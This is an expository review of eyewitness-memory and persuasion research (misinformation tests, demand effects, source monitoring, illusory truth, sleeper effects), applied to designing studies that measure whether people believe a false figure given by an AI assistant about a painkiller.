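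Loftus and colleagues preferred a test in which people divide 100 points among four options. Someone fairly sure of the hammer might give it 70 points and each of the other tools 10, while someone with no idea would give 25 to each. William Benzing used this method in a 1985 honours thesis and found that misinformation impaired performance even when the screwdriver was not an option, but the effect was much smaller than on the ordinary test. Loftus and colleagues conceded that this partly supported McCloskey and Zaragoza, because many wrong answers on the ordinary test seemed to come from people who had never stored the original detail and leaned towards the suggested one.

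Another objection was that people may remember a mixture of the two details, and the modified test has no option that matches a mixture. In experiments Loftus published in 1977, participants saw a green car drive past an accident, and some later read that it was blue. When they picked its colour from a wheel of 30 shades, those who had read "blue" tended to choose blue or bluish green. A bluish-green answer could be a deliberate compromise between two intact memories, but Loftus and colleagues doubted this because people defended such answers with great conviction.

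Participants may also compromise between a number the AI gave and one from another source. Someone who vaguely recalls forty minutes from the leaflet and ten from the assistant may say "about twenty-five". A researcher who counts only "ten minutes" as a sign of the assistant's influence would miss its effect on this answer.

Robert Belli offered a different test in 1989. As Loftus and Hoffman (1989) describe it, each participant answered yes or no to a single question about the tool, which named either the original one or one that nobody had mentioned. If participants merely adopt the suggestion, accuracy should fall for the original tool and rise by the same amount for the new one. A person who thinks the tool was a screwdriver wrongly says no to the hammer and correctly says no to the wrench. In the round-number example, if people with no memory otherwise say yes half the time, correct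 answers fall from 70% to 55% for the hammer and rise from 70% to 85% for the wrench. A fall larger than the rise would mean that something else is also happening.

Belli found that misled participants said yes to the original tool, the hammer, less often and were better at rejecting the new one, the wrench. He concluded that people had adopted the suggestion and that it had also interfered with their memory. Tversky and Tuchin, who asked each participant about all three tools, likewise concluded that the original memory had become harder to retrieve, though they could not rule out that some memories had been overwritten. But people who remember the hammer and defer to the description also say no to the hammer, and they would have rejected the wrench anyway. Deference could therefore partly explain a fall in yes answers to the hammer that is larger than the rise in correct rejections of the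 wrench.

Reaction times give some evidence about how common deference is. If people remember both tools and have to decide which to report, a wrong answer should take them longer. In the 1989 experiment by Loftus and colleagues, students chose the false detail about as quickly and confidently as they chose details they really remembered. On the modified test, misinformation slowed answers without lowering accuracy. This fits a student who expects to see "screwdriver" and has to think again when it is missing, even if the description erased nothing from memory.

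Reaction times would be less informative in the painkiller study. The students were told to choose what they had seen in the slides, so they probably didn't take the question as a test of what they had read. If Owen thinks the researcher is asking about the text, he has no conflict to resolve and can say "ten minutes" as quickly and confidently as Ruth.

A meta-analysis of studies that used the modified test, *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994), found that misinformation can lower scores on it. The studies that found this effect also had higher recognition scores, which makes sense because misinformation can't damage a memory that people never had. McCloskey and Zaragoza were therefore probably wrong if they meant that misinformation never harms memory, but they were right that the ordinary test exaggerates the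 harm and that many people give the suggested answer because they have no other answer to give.

### Why the modified test does not measure belief

People probably lack any other answer even more often when the information comes from an AI. Participants in the eyewitness experiments had at least seen the hammer a few minutes earlier, whereas many people who ask an assistant about a painkiller have never known how fast it works. Samir has only the assistant's answer to go on, just as a student who didn't notice the hammer has only the description.

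Applied here, the modified test would ask readers to choose between forty minutes and, say, twenty-five, leaving out the assistant's ten. It would show whether the assistant had damaged anyone's knowledge of the correct figure, but not how many people believe the false one.

Suppose 40% of readers know the correct figure and keep it, and half of the other 60% come to believe the assistant. Then 30% of all readers have an induced false belief. The modified test doesn't offer the assistant's figure of ten minutes, so these readers guess between forty and twenty-five, as they would have done without reading the answer. The group scores 70%, the same as a control group that never saw the answer, and the test shows no effect despite the false beliefs.

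McCloskey and Zaragoza designed their test to find out what had happened to the memory of the hammer. A person who didn't remember the tool, and sincerely thought it was a screwdriver because she had read the description, was a nuisance for them. Research on deceptive AI needs to count the people who hold such a belief.

The eyewitness debate also tends to group together two kinds of deference that matter here. A participant who remembers the hammer but trusts the description more than his own memory may now believe that there was a screwdriver. Another may be sure of the hammer and say "screwdriver" only because the experimenter seems to want it. Both remember the original, but only the first has a false belief. Loftus and two colleagues tried to identify participants of the second kind in a 1978 experiment and concluded that only 12% of misled participants were clearly responding to what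 the experimenter seemed to want. Some of the others may have been doing so less obviously.

### How far do people try to please researchers?

The psychologist Martin Orne warned in 1962 that participants try to be good subjects by guessing what the experimenter hopes to find and then helping her find it. A participant in the painkiller study who does this produces a demand effect. Researchers have since tried to measure demand effects by creating them on purpose.

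de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks from economics, such as dividing money with a stranger. They told some participants that they expected people with these instructions to give, work or invest more than usual, and told others that they expected less. If an open hint like this pushes people harder than whatever they might guess for themselves, their natural behaviour should lie somewhere between the two groups.

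The gap between the groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. For bell-shaped data, that would move an average participant to about the 55th percentile. The gap ranged from almost nothing for unpaid effort to 0.29 standard deviations for people deciding how much money to return to someone who had trusted them with it.

In a stronger version, the researchers told participants "You will do us a favor" by doing more, or less, than they normally would. The average gap between those asked to do more and those asked to do less was 0.6 standard deviations, and for one task it reached 1.06. People can evidently change their behaviour considerably when asked, but few experimenters ask so openly, and de Quidt and colleagues concluded that demand effects in typical studies are probably small.

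Those tasks involved choices, often about money, whereas a study of AI answers asks people what they think. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) is closer to such a study. The researchers repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people in the United States, on topics such as whether a white supremacist group should be allowed to hold a rally. Telling randomly selected participants what the researchers expected to find did not make the experiments' effects any larger.

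Next they offered some participants a bonus of $0.25 for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by about five in another. It had no detectable effect on participants recruited through the survey company Qualtrics.

Some participants might have guessed the hypothesis without help, so Mummolo and Peterson also looked at people who had correctly guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment in the same survey. The next experiment's effect was six points larger for them than for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the difference were real and entirely due to demand, it would inflate the average effect by only two or three points, for example from 18 to 21.

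One reason for these small numbers is that many participants don't pay much attention. Mummolo and Peterson found that a sizeable share could not pick out the hypothesis from a list even after reading it in the instructions. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays a sceptical reading of their result by a researcher named Sood, who thinks inattention may be the whole explanation. Some evidence for this is that the Mechanical Turk workers, the more attentive of the two groups, were also the ones who responded to the bonus. If Sood is right, getting participants to read an AI's answer carefully may also get them to think harder about the study's purpose.

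Later work mostly agrees that demand effects are small, though not that they are always absent. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies that gave participants explicit hints. On average, the hints moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% interval 0.12 to 0.31), but the effects varied from study to study. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports none among 2,254 people. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tried to make well-known results disappear or reverse by pushing participants hard in opposite directions, but failed with all three groups. In their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) also judge the likely impact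 to be limited and say good design is normally enough to deal with it.

Demand effects could also make an AI's answer look less harmful than it is. Participants who suspect that the study is about gullibility may avoid repeating the assistant's figure even if they believe it. Mummolo and Peterson mention earlier research on "negativistic" participants, who do the opposite of what they think the researcher wants. De Quidt and colleagues found that people on average complied with requests rather than defying them. But these researchers told participants openly what they wanted, and nobody risked looking foolish by complying.

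### Small demand effects do not rule out misread questions

If Owen takes the question as a reading test, he says "ten minutes" because he has misunderstood the question, not because he wants to please anyone. The studies above were not designed to detect that mistake, so they don't show that most people who say "ten minutes" believe it. De Quidt and colleagues say that they study what participants infer about the experimenter's objective, and they mention how people interpret a task as a separate matter.

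The method that Mummolo and Peterson used shows why it would miss people like Owen. They measured

*demand effect = (treated − control, when participants know the hypothesis) − (treated − control, when they do not)*

In the earlier example, 30 of 100 readers and 12 of 100 people in the control group believed the ten-minute claim. Suppose another 25 readers don't believe it but say "ten minutes" because they think they are taking a reading test. Then 55 readers say "ten minutes", and the AI's answer seems to have misled 43 people in 100 instead of 18.

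Suppose the researcher repeats the study and tells everyone that she expects the assistant's answer to affect what people say. If nobody tries to help her and the same proportion misread the question, she gets 43 points again. The estimated demand effect is 43 − 43 = 0, although 25 of the 43 points come from people who misread the question. Paying participants for correct answers might not help either, because someone who thinks he is taking a reading test would expect to earn the money by saying "ten minutes".

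## What happens when people forget that the AI was the source?

People who forget that a claim came from an AI may credit it to a more reliable source, or take it for something they have always known. If they had a reason to distrust the AI, they may also stop doubting the claim for that reason. Two experiments with AI material show that people often forget which material an AI wrote, but neither measured whether they believed it. The evidence that forgetting a source can raise belief comes from research on trivia, stories and persuasion that did not use AI output.

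### How people work out where a memory came from

If a friend asked how fast the painkiller works, Marta, who has forgotten that the answer came from the assistant, would say "ten minutes" without sensing that anything was missing. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the usual explanation for this kind of error, the source-monitoring framework. In this framework, memories have no labels naming their origins, so people infer a memory's origin from its qualities, such as its sights and sounds, its time and place, and the accompanying feelings and thoughts. For example, a memory of talking to a neighbour usually includes a face and a voice, while a memory of solving a problem includes some trace of the effort.

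People usually judge where a memory came from quickly and without conscious reflection, as Lindsay (1994) explains in *Memory Source Monitoring and Eyewitness Testimony*. They can also reason more slowly, and they want more evidence when more is at stake. Over lunch, Marta may accept a vague feeling that she read the figure in the leaflet. Before giving the pill to a child, she might require a memory of the leaflet itself, find that she has none, and admit that she doesn't know where she got the figure, even though her memory hasn't changed. A source-monitoring error can therefore come from too little detail in the memory or too low a standard for judging it, and the format of a researcher's question can change that standard.

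The consequences vary widely. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Source Monitoring*, mentions people who tell a joke to the person they heard it from, and people who mistake a dream of sexual abuse for a real childhood event.

The framework suggests how the painkiller claim could turn into something Marta has "always known". Just after reading, she remembers the chat window, the question and the figure. The window is a poor clue, because every answer from the assistant appears in the same place and type, and in much the same tone. Zindulka and colleagues argue that AI output often lacks the details that people need to identify a source. A week later, Marta may remember only the figure. People know that Paris is the capital of France without remembering who told them, and most general knowledge is like this. A figure that comes to mind easily, without any memory of reading it, therefore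 resembles general knowledge. She might name the leaflet as her source simply because facts about medicines usually come from leaflets.

*Erroneous memories arising from repeated attempts to remember* (2004) reports that source confusions can increase when people repeatedly go over their memories without considering where they came from. The errors appeared in free recall as well as forced recall, so they were not merely guesses. If this applies to AI answers, repeating the figure to friends could make Marta forget sooner that it came from the assistant.

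### Trivia on AI and human websites

Metzger and colleagues tested whether people notice AI authorship when nobody tells them to. They asked 101 German speakers to imagine they were looking things up for a pub quiz. The participants read short descriptions of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written content. They then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. After an unrelated task, they took an unexpected memory test. It mixed the 84 statements with 42 new ones, and participants had to say whether each statement was new and, if not, which site it had appeared on.

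Counting correct answers would overstate what people remembered, because someone who remembers nothing about the source will sometimes guess the right site. Metzger and colleagues therefore used a multinomial processing tree, a statistical model that treats each answer as the result of a series of steps. They estimated the probability of each step by finding the values that best reproduced the participants' answers.

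| Step in the model | AI-written sites | Human-written sites |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise an old statement as old, or a new one as new (*D*) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| If an old statement is recognised, remember the exact website (*c*) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| If the website is forgotten, remember whether it was AI or human (*d*) | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| If that is forgotten too, guess an AI site (*a*) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| If a statement is not recognised, guess that it is old (*b*) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

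These estimates make it possible to work out how often participants assigned a recognised AI statement to one of the AI sites. They could do so by remembering the exact website, by remembering only that it was an AI site, or by guessing:

*c + (1 − c) × [d + (1 − d) × a] = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.51 ≈ 0.515*

The average participant recognised about 33 of the 42 AI statements, and assigned about 17 of those to AI sites and 16 to human ones. Guessing would have been right 51% of the time. For recognised statements from human-written sites, the same calculation gives a 57% chance of choosing a human site, compared with 49% by guessing.

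The estimate of zero has a standard error of 0.06, so the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.12. Even then, participants would have assigned only about 57% of recognised AI statements to an AI site. Given this uncertainty, the apparent advantage for human authorship (0.12 against 0.00) could easily be due to chance.

More importantly, Metzger and colleagues caution that participants may not have paid attention to sources at all, since they hardly remembered individual websites of either kind. In that case, the experiment shows what happens when people ignore sources, and AI authorship may have had little to do with it. Someone who asks an assistant a question has much more reason to notice who is answering. The result probably applies better to people who skim search results, some of which an AI wrote. Metzger and colleagues plan a follow-up that makes the sources more prominent.

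### Ideas and sentences made with a chatbot

Participants in the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues could not have overlooked the AI, because they had to work with it. Each participant produced five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about every idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and had to copy its text instead of typing their own. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. If they remembered working on one, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the sentence.

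| Idea made | Sentence written | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With the chatbot | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With the chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With the chatbot | With the chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report the differences as changes in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The odds of correctly naming an idea's source were about 12 to 1 (92.4/7.6) when participants had done everything alone. They fell by 95%, to 0.6 to 1 (37.7/62.3), when participants had written up a chatbot's idea themselves, and by 86% when the chatbot had only written the sentence. The odds of correctly naming the sentence's source fell by 65% when the chatbot had supplied only the idea and by 63% when it had supplied only the sentence.

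People would score 50% by guessing, so a score of 37.7% means they usually claimed the chatbot's idea as their own. Writing the sentence themselves seems to have misled them. They claimed a chatbot's idea 62.3% of the time when they had written the sentence, but only 20.7% of the time when the chatbot had written it. The source-monitoring framework would predict this if people took their memory of the effort of writing as a sign that the idea was theirs. By the same reasoning, a reader who puts an assistant's claim into her own words, perhaps in notes or a message to a friend, may be especially likely to forget that it came from the assistant.

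Participants overestimated their own accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. When they had written up a chatbot's idea, their confidence in their answers about its source averaged 80 out of 100, although most of those answers were wrong. In these cases they were hardly more confident when right than when wrong. A participant who firmly denies having learned something from an AI may therefore be mistaken.

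Zindulka and colleagues also used a multinomial model to estimate that participants who recognised a solution remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When they had forgotten the source, they tended to claim ideas as their own and credit sentences to the AI. These figures are far higher than those of Metzger and colleagues, despite the longer delay, presumably because using a chatbot is more memorable than reading a screenshot. It probably also helped that participants saw the full sentences again. More than half said that features such as tone, grammar or length could help them tell who had written a text. A participant answering a question about a painkiller would usually not have the assistant's wording in front of her.

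The experiment tests memory for authorship and can't show what people believe. A proposal to use eco-friendly packaging is neither true nor false, and nobody asked participants whether their solutions would work. People can contribute to a text, remember it a week later and still be wrong about what the AI contributed, and this is the finding that carries over to false claims.

### Why a familiar claim seems true

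People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The ratings rose for repeated statements, both true and false. Psychologists call this the truth effect, or the illusory truth effect when the statement is false. A common explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

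In 1992, Ian Begg, Ann Anas and Suzanne Farinacci studied what happens when people have good reason to reject a repeated statement. They paired statements with sources that participants knew to be either truthful or untruthful. Someone who remembers that a statement came from an untruthful source should call it false, so only familiarity could make it seem true. Participants still rated statements from untruthful sources as truer than new ones, unless the sources were especially memorable.

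Begg and colleagues separated the two influences. Let *R* be the chance that a person recollects the source, and *F* the chance that the statement seems true to her when she doesn't. If the two are independent, then

*chance of answering "true", truthful source = R + (1 − R) × F*

*chance of answering "true", untruthful source = (1 − R) × F*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people call 70% of the statements from truthful sources true, 50% of those from untruthful sources, and 45% of new statements. The difference between the first two gives *R* = 0.20, and *F* is then 0.50/0.80, or about 0.63. If everyone now forgets the sources but the statements stay just as familiar, people call about 63% of the statements from both kinds of source true. They believe more of the untruthful sources' statements because they have lost their reason to reject them, and fewer of the truthful sources' statements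 because they have lost a reason to accept them.

In the experiments, impairing people's control over their recollection reduced *R* but left *F* unchanged. If the same holds for AI answers, a tired or hurried reader could still find an assistant's claims familiar but no longer benefit from knowing that the assistant is unreliable.

*On the relationship between recognition judgments and truth judgments* (Nadarevic and Erdfelder, 2025) reports three experiments in which people rated statements as truer when they thought they had encountered them before. The difference was larger when they were certain of their memory. Judged truth was also more strongly associated with whether people thought they had encountered a statement than with whether they actually had. This doesn't prove that recognising a statement makes people believe it, because a statement that fits what someone already knows may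 seem both familiar and true. But it suggests that clearly remembering a statement doesn't protect people from mistaking familiarity for truth. Metzger and colleagues' participants recognised most statements but had almost no idea where they came from, which may be when familiarity affects belief most.

### Can familiarity override what people know?

Owen knows that the painkiller takes forty minutes, and this might protect him from the familiarity of "ten". Schmidt and Heck (2026) tested whether knowledge protects people in this way in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, with three experiments on 618 people in Germany. Participants first rated how interesting they found 36 trivia statements. After a puzzle, they judged whether each of 72 statements was true or false, including some they had just seen. For half of the statements, most people in an earlier study had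 known the answer, and for the rest they had done little better than guessing. Before judging, participants learned roughly what proportion of the statements was true.

In the third experiment, they could more than double their fee by answering correctly. Repetition still made them more likely to accept false statements:

| False statements | Judged true when new | Judged true when repeated |
|---|---|---|
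| Answer widely known, participants told that 25% are true | 19.2% | 25.3% |
| Answer widely known, told that 75% are true | 29.2% | 43.9% |
| Answer little known, told that 25% are true | 37.4% | 42.4% |
| Answer little known, told that 75% are true | 52.2% | 63.6% |

Given the payments and the instructions, participants were probably trying to judge what was true, not recall what they had read, yet familiarity still influenced them. It influenced them more when they expected most statements to be true, and people may expect the same of an assistant that is usually right.

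Schmidt and Heck compared two explanations, both of which Lisa Fazio and colleagues had proposed in 2015. In one, people search their knowledge first and rely on familiarity only if they find nothing. In the other, familiarity sometimes comes first, and people who rely on it never consult their knowledge. If *K* is the chance of finding the answer in memory, *F* the chance of relying on familiarity and *G* the chance of guessing "true", the probability of accepting a false statement is

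*knowledge first: (1 − K) × F + (1 − K) × (1 − F) × G*

*familiarity first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G*

If *K* = 0.5 and *G* = 0.4, both versions give a 20% chance that someone will call a new false statement true, since *F* is zero. If repetition raises *F* to 0.2, the chance rises to 26% when knowledge comes first and 36% when familiarity comes first. The two versions always give the same result for true statements, so they differ only on false ones. If knowledge comes first, Owen won't call the ten-minute claim true as long as he can recall the forty minutes. If familiarity comes first, he may sometimes call it true even though he knows better.

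The familiarity-first model fitted the data in all three experiments, and the original knowledge-first model failed in the second and third. However, the experiments could not rule out a knowledge-first model that allows people to know more about true statements than false ones, and this model did best in some analyses of the first two experiments. It is also unclear what *F* measures. In the second and third experiments, *F* changed with the proportion of statements that participants thought were true, which is hard to explain if it only reflects how easily they processed a statement.

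Owen's answer would be hard to classify if familiarity did mislead him in this way. He would sincerely endorse the claim, so his answer would not be a report of what the assistant said. But he might reject the claim a moment later if somebody asked him to think about it, and he would probably still allow forty minutes before a dental appointment. Endorsements that come from familiarity may therefore be less stable than beliefs people reason from. But they are not always hesitant. *The illusory certainty*, which analysed judgments made ten minutes and one week after people first saw the statements, reports that repetition also made people more confident in their judgments.

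### Mistaking a new claim for old knowledge

Familiarity can also mislead people about when they learned something. In 2003, Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger had people read short stories that contained facts and errors about the world. For example, a character might call the instrument for navigating by the stars a compass instead of a sextant. On a later general knowledge test, participants gave some of these errors as answers. They often knew the information had been in a story, but reading it there also made them more likely to say they had known it before the experiment.

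This illusion of prior knowledge differs from forgetting the source, because a person can remember reading the claim in the story and still think she already knew it. In the painkiller example, a participant could correctly report that the assistant said ten minutes but add, sincerely and wrongly, that she knew this before. She would then sound like Helen, who did hold the belief before the study. A researcher who excluded everyone claiming prior knowledge would therefore exclude some of the people the assistant had misled. A control group avoids this problem because nobody has to remember when they learned the figure.

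The stories were fiction, which readers know may contain invented details. An assistant states its answers as fact, so readers may have even less reason to separate its claims from what they already know. But people often ask an assistant because they don't know the answer, and remembering that they had to ask could protect them from the illusion.

### Does belief grow as people forget the source?

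If people forget that a source was unreliable before they forget what it said, their belief in what it said should grow over time. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect. The name comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Carl Hovland and colleagues found that a film about the Battle of Britain had changed some of the soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days.

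The Yale experiment by Hovland and Weiss seemed to show the same thing. Over four weeks, students came to agree more with articles from distrusted sources and less with articles from trusted ones. In 1953, Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested whether students really forget the sources. They played high-school students a talk in favour of treating young offenders leniently. Some heard it from a respectable speaker and others from a disreputable one. Three weeks later, the speaker's reputation made little difference to the students' opinions unless the researchers reminded them who had spoken. Many students evidently remembered something about the speaker but had not thought of him when they gave their opinions. Owen could likewise distrust an assistant and still repeat its figure without thinking of where he read it.

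The evidence for the sleeper effect is disputed, partly because researchers have used the name both for an actual rise in belief and for a narrowing gap between two groups. Suppose that belief in the ten-minute claim falls from 30% to 20% among readers who trust the assistant, and rises from 12% to 18% among readers who were warned about it. The warned readers show a true sleeper effect, because more of them believe the claim than at first. If their figure had stayed at 12%, the gap would still have narrowed, but only because fewer of the trusting readers believed the claim. In 1974, Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald tried repeatedly to find an actual increase, failed, and asked whether it was time to lay the effect to rest.

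Later researchers did find the sleeper effect, under fairly narrow conditions. In 1988, Anthony Pratkanis, Greenwald and two colleagues reported 16 experiments and a replication of an earlier success. They obtained the effect reliably when participants noted the important arguments, learned only afterwards that the message was untrustworthy, then immediately rated how far they trusted the communicator. They concluded that the message and the warning have separate effects and the warning's effect fades faster. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín likewise found larger increases in persuasion over time when the warning came after the message, when both had a strong effect at first, and when people were able and motivated to think about the message.

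Some AI answers would meet these conditions. A user may study an answer carefully because she needs it, and only afterwards read that the assistant is often wrong about medicines. But the sleeper studies mostly measured opinions, and her belief in "ten minutes" can grow this way only if she remembers the figure.

The effect also depends on whether people already distrusted the AI. Metzger and colleagues cite several studies in which people valued or trusted content less when they thought an AI had made it. Such people might believe a claim more after forgetting its source. Ruth, by contrast, believes the ten-minute claim because the assistant said it. If she forgets that it did, she loses that reason, and only the claim's familiarity supports it.

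## Which wordings separate "the AI said it" from "it is true"?

To reliably separate remembering what an AI said from believing it, a researcher needs at least two questions, one about what the AI said and one about what the participant thinks is true. Eyewitness research shows how much the wording matters, because fewer people claim to have seen a detail when they can answer that they read about it. But eyewitness researchers ask where a memory came from, and people can know they read a claim somewhere and still believe it. A survey about fake news comes closer to what a study of AI answers needs, though none of this evidence involves AI output.

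### Letting people say that they read it

In *Misled Subjects May Know More Than Their Performance Implies*, Zaragoza and Koshmider (1989) showed people slides, gave them a partly false description, and then gave some of them a forced-choice test. These people chose correctly less often when the description had misled them about a detail than when it had not. On its own, this result suggests that the description damaged or replaced some of their memories.

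Other participants could say that they saw a detail, that they read it, or that it was consistent or inconsistent with what they remembered. This time, misinformation did not make people more likely to say that they had seen a false detail. Someone who remembers a screwdriver only from the description can answer "read" without claiming to have seen it.

These results come from different people giving different kinds of answers, so they show that the effect depends on the test, but not how much. Lindsay and Johnson (1989) compared two tests more directly in *The Eyewitness Suggestibility Effect and Memory for Source*. Participants saw a picture and then read a text that mentioned things that weren't in the picture. Some then answered yes or no to whether each thing had been in the picture. Others said whether it came from the picture, the text, both or neither. The text misled people who answered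 yes or no, but the misinformation effect disappeared among those who chose a source.

One explanation, from the source-monitoring framework, is that a yes-or-no question about the picture lets people rely on whether something seems familiar, while a list of sources prompts them to think about why it seems familiar.

Nuest (1993) objects in *And That's the Way It Was?* that Lindsay and Johnson's participants read the misleading text immediately after seeing the picture, whereas real witnesses may testify years later. Delay matters because a list of sources can only help people who still remember something about the source. The participants who read trivia on AI and human websites also chose from a list, and they mostly guessed.

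In *Rate of False Source Attributions Depends on How Questions Are Asked*, Dodson and Johnson (1993) found that people made fewer false claims to have seen a picture when the test listed all the sources than when it asked yes-or-no questions.

The same choice arises with AI answers. Suppose Marta has forgotten that the assistant gave her a figure, and a researcher asks, "Did the leaflet say that the painkiller works in ten minutes?" She finds the figure familiar and can't think of another reason why, so she says yes. If the researcher asks whether she read it in the leaflet, in the assistant's answer, in both or in neither, she at least has to consider the assistant. A yes-or-no question about the assistant can produce the opposite error. Helen, who heard the figure from a neighbour, might say yes even if she was in the control group and the assistant never mentioned painkillers to her.

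### Errors that a list of sources does not prevent

Some people sincerely think they saw something that they only read or heard about, and giving them more answer options doesn't always correct this. Zaragoza and Lane (1994, *Source Misattributions and the Suggestibility of Eyewitness Memory*) found that even when tests asked about the source, people claimed to remember seeing details that had only been suggested to them. They did so more often when the suggestion came in questions they had to answer than when it came in a narrative. An assistant can also put a claim into a question, as in "Since the pill works in ten minutes, when is your appointment?" Readers may find such claims harder to trace, but this is a guess, because the experiments involved no conversation with an assistant.

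Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994), in *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, did more to help people avoid the error. In their first experiment, 72 students watched 79 slides and then read a narrative that, for example, named the wrong brand of coffee. Before the test, the researchers told them that the narrative was mostly accurate but had some details wrong. The students then wrote down every version of a detail that they remembered. If they remembered the same version from both the slides and the narrative, they were to write it twice.

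The students gave a false detail in answer to 117 questions, and in 11 of those cases (9.4%) they wrote it twice, indicating that they thought they had seen it as well as read it. This error was fairly rare, but it occurred despite a clear warning and only 12 minutes after the slides. Some of the 11 may have been slips in following complicated instructions. Students also wrote the original detail twice in 2 of 53 cases, claiming to have read something they had only seen. The difference between the two error rates was not statistically significant.

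On about a quarter of the questions where the narrative was false, these students wrote down both the original detail and the false one. Allowing only one answer would have hidden much of what they knew, because they would have looked either entirely accurate or entirely misled. The researchers had encouraged them to write down anything they even vaguely remembered, so some of these pairs probably include a lucky guess.

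Even letting students give two answers didn't remove the effect of guessing. Students recalled the original detail for 36.8% of the questions where the narrative was false and 47.2% of the others. But when Belli and colleagues repeated the procedure with slides that left out the critical details, they estimated that guessing alone would produce correct answers to 2.8% and 7.8% of these questions, respectively. Guessing could therefore account for about half of the gap. Students who already had the narrative's answer to write down apparently felt less need to guess another.

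A larger and more recent experiment found many more apparent source errors. Sharma, Spearing and colleagues (2024), in *Distress reactions and susceptibility to misinformation for an analogue trauma event*, showed 243 people a short film about a car crash. Participants then heard a spoken summary that gave false versions of six details, repeated six correctly and left out another six. After two other memory tests, they saw the true and false versions of all 18 details and said where they had come across each one. The table gives their answers.

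| Detail in the test | "Video only" | "Summary only" | "Both" | "No memory" | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, mentioned in the summary | 0% | 22% | 33% | 31% | 13% |
| False, from a topic the summary left out | 0% | 7% | 19% | 53% | 21% |
| True, in the film but not in the summary | 2% | 5% | 55% | 21% | 17% |
| True, in the film and in the summary | 1% | 13% | 62% | 14% | 10% |

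The 33% in the first row, taken literally, is how often people placed a false detail from the summary in the film. They also answered "both" for 19% of the false details that were in neither the film nor the summary. For true details, they chose "both" almost as often when the summary left the detail out as when it repeated it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may generally have picked "both" because it seemed safer. Subtracting the 19% from the 33% gives a rough estimate of how often the summary itself led people to answer "both", which is 14 percentage points.

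That estimate of 19% may itself be too high, because participants took a true-or-false test before the source test. One statement in the first test was that a passenger had died by hitting her head on the dashboard, when in the film she breaks her neck. People whose summary had left out her death could have read about the dashboard there, so the detail may have seemed familiar when it came up again in the source test.

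An AI study could drop "both" and ask about each source separately, but yes-or-no questions of this kind produced more false claims in Dodson and Johnson's experiment. A reasonable compromise is to show the whole list of sources, let people tick every one that applies, and include some claims that the assistant never made. The researcher can then see how often people tick "the assistant" by mistake.

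### Knowing both versions and giving the wrong one

People can also give the false answer to a clear question even when they remember the true one. Polczyk (2017), in *The "memory" misinformation effect may not be caused by memory failures*, showed 424 students in Kraków a film of a robbery in which a yellow car hits another car. All but 17 of them then read a summary that called the car red. When he asked about the car in the film, 123 of the 407 misled students (30.2%) answered red, compared with one of the other 17.

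Most researchers would count those 123 answers as errors of memory or of source monitoring. Polczyk instead told the students that the text had differed from the film and asked which differences they had noticed. During his three experiments he also asked people what the film had shown and what the text had said. Many of those who had given the false answer could report both correctly.

He was building on a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Hartmut Blank, in which participants noticed the contradictions in up to half of cases. When unwarned participants noticed one, they still gave the false answer more than 40% of the time. Their main reason was that they doubted their own memory.

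Polczyk asked the students in Kraków about the film, and they understood the question, but some still preferred the text's answer to their own. A precise question is therefore not enough to reveal what people remember, and the researcher has to ask for each version separately. In the painkiller study, that means asking participants who have seen both the leaflet and the assistant's answer what was in each.

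These people were not necessarily like Owen. A student who trusted the text more than his own eyes may have believed the car was red when he answered, and gone back to yellow only because Polczyk told him the text contained errors. If so, his later answer reflected his memory accurately but misrepresented what he had believed a few minutes earlier. Hindsight is also a problem, because people who know there were differences can easily claim to have noticed them. Being able to name both colours is therefore better evidence than saying yes to "Did you notice a difference?"

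### Why "I read it" can go with "I believe it"

In an eyewitness experiment, a participant who says he only read about the screwdriver has avoided the error the researchers are looking for. In a study of AI answers, researchers can conclude much less from the same reply. Ruth would correctly say that she read the ten-minute figure in the assistant's answer, and she would still expect the pill to work in ten minutes. A participant can therefore score perfectly on a source test and still hold the belief the study is supposed to count.

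This also limits what Zaragoza and Koshmider's result can show. Their participants did not claim more often that they had seen the false detail, but someone who answered "read" or "consistent" may still have thought the tool was a screwdriver, perhaps because she didn't remember the tool from the slides and trusted the description.

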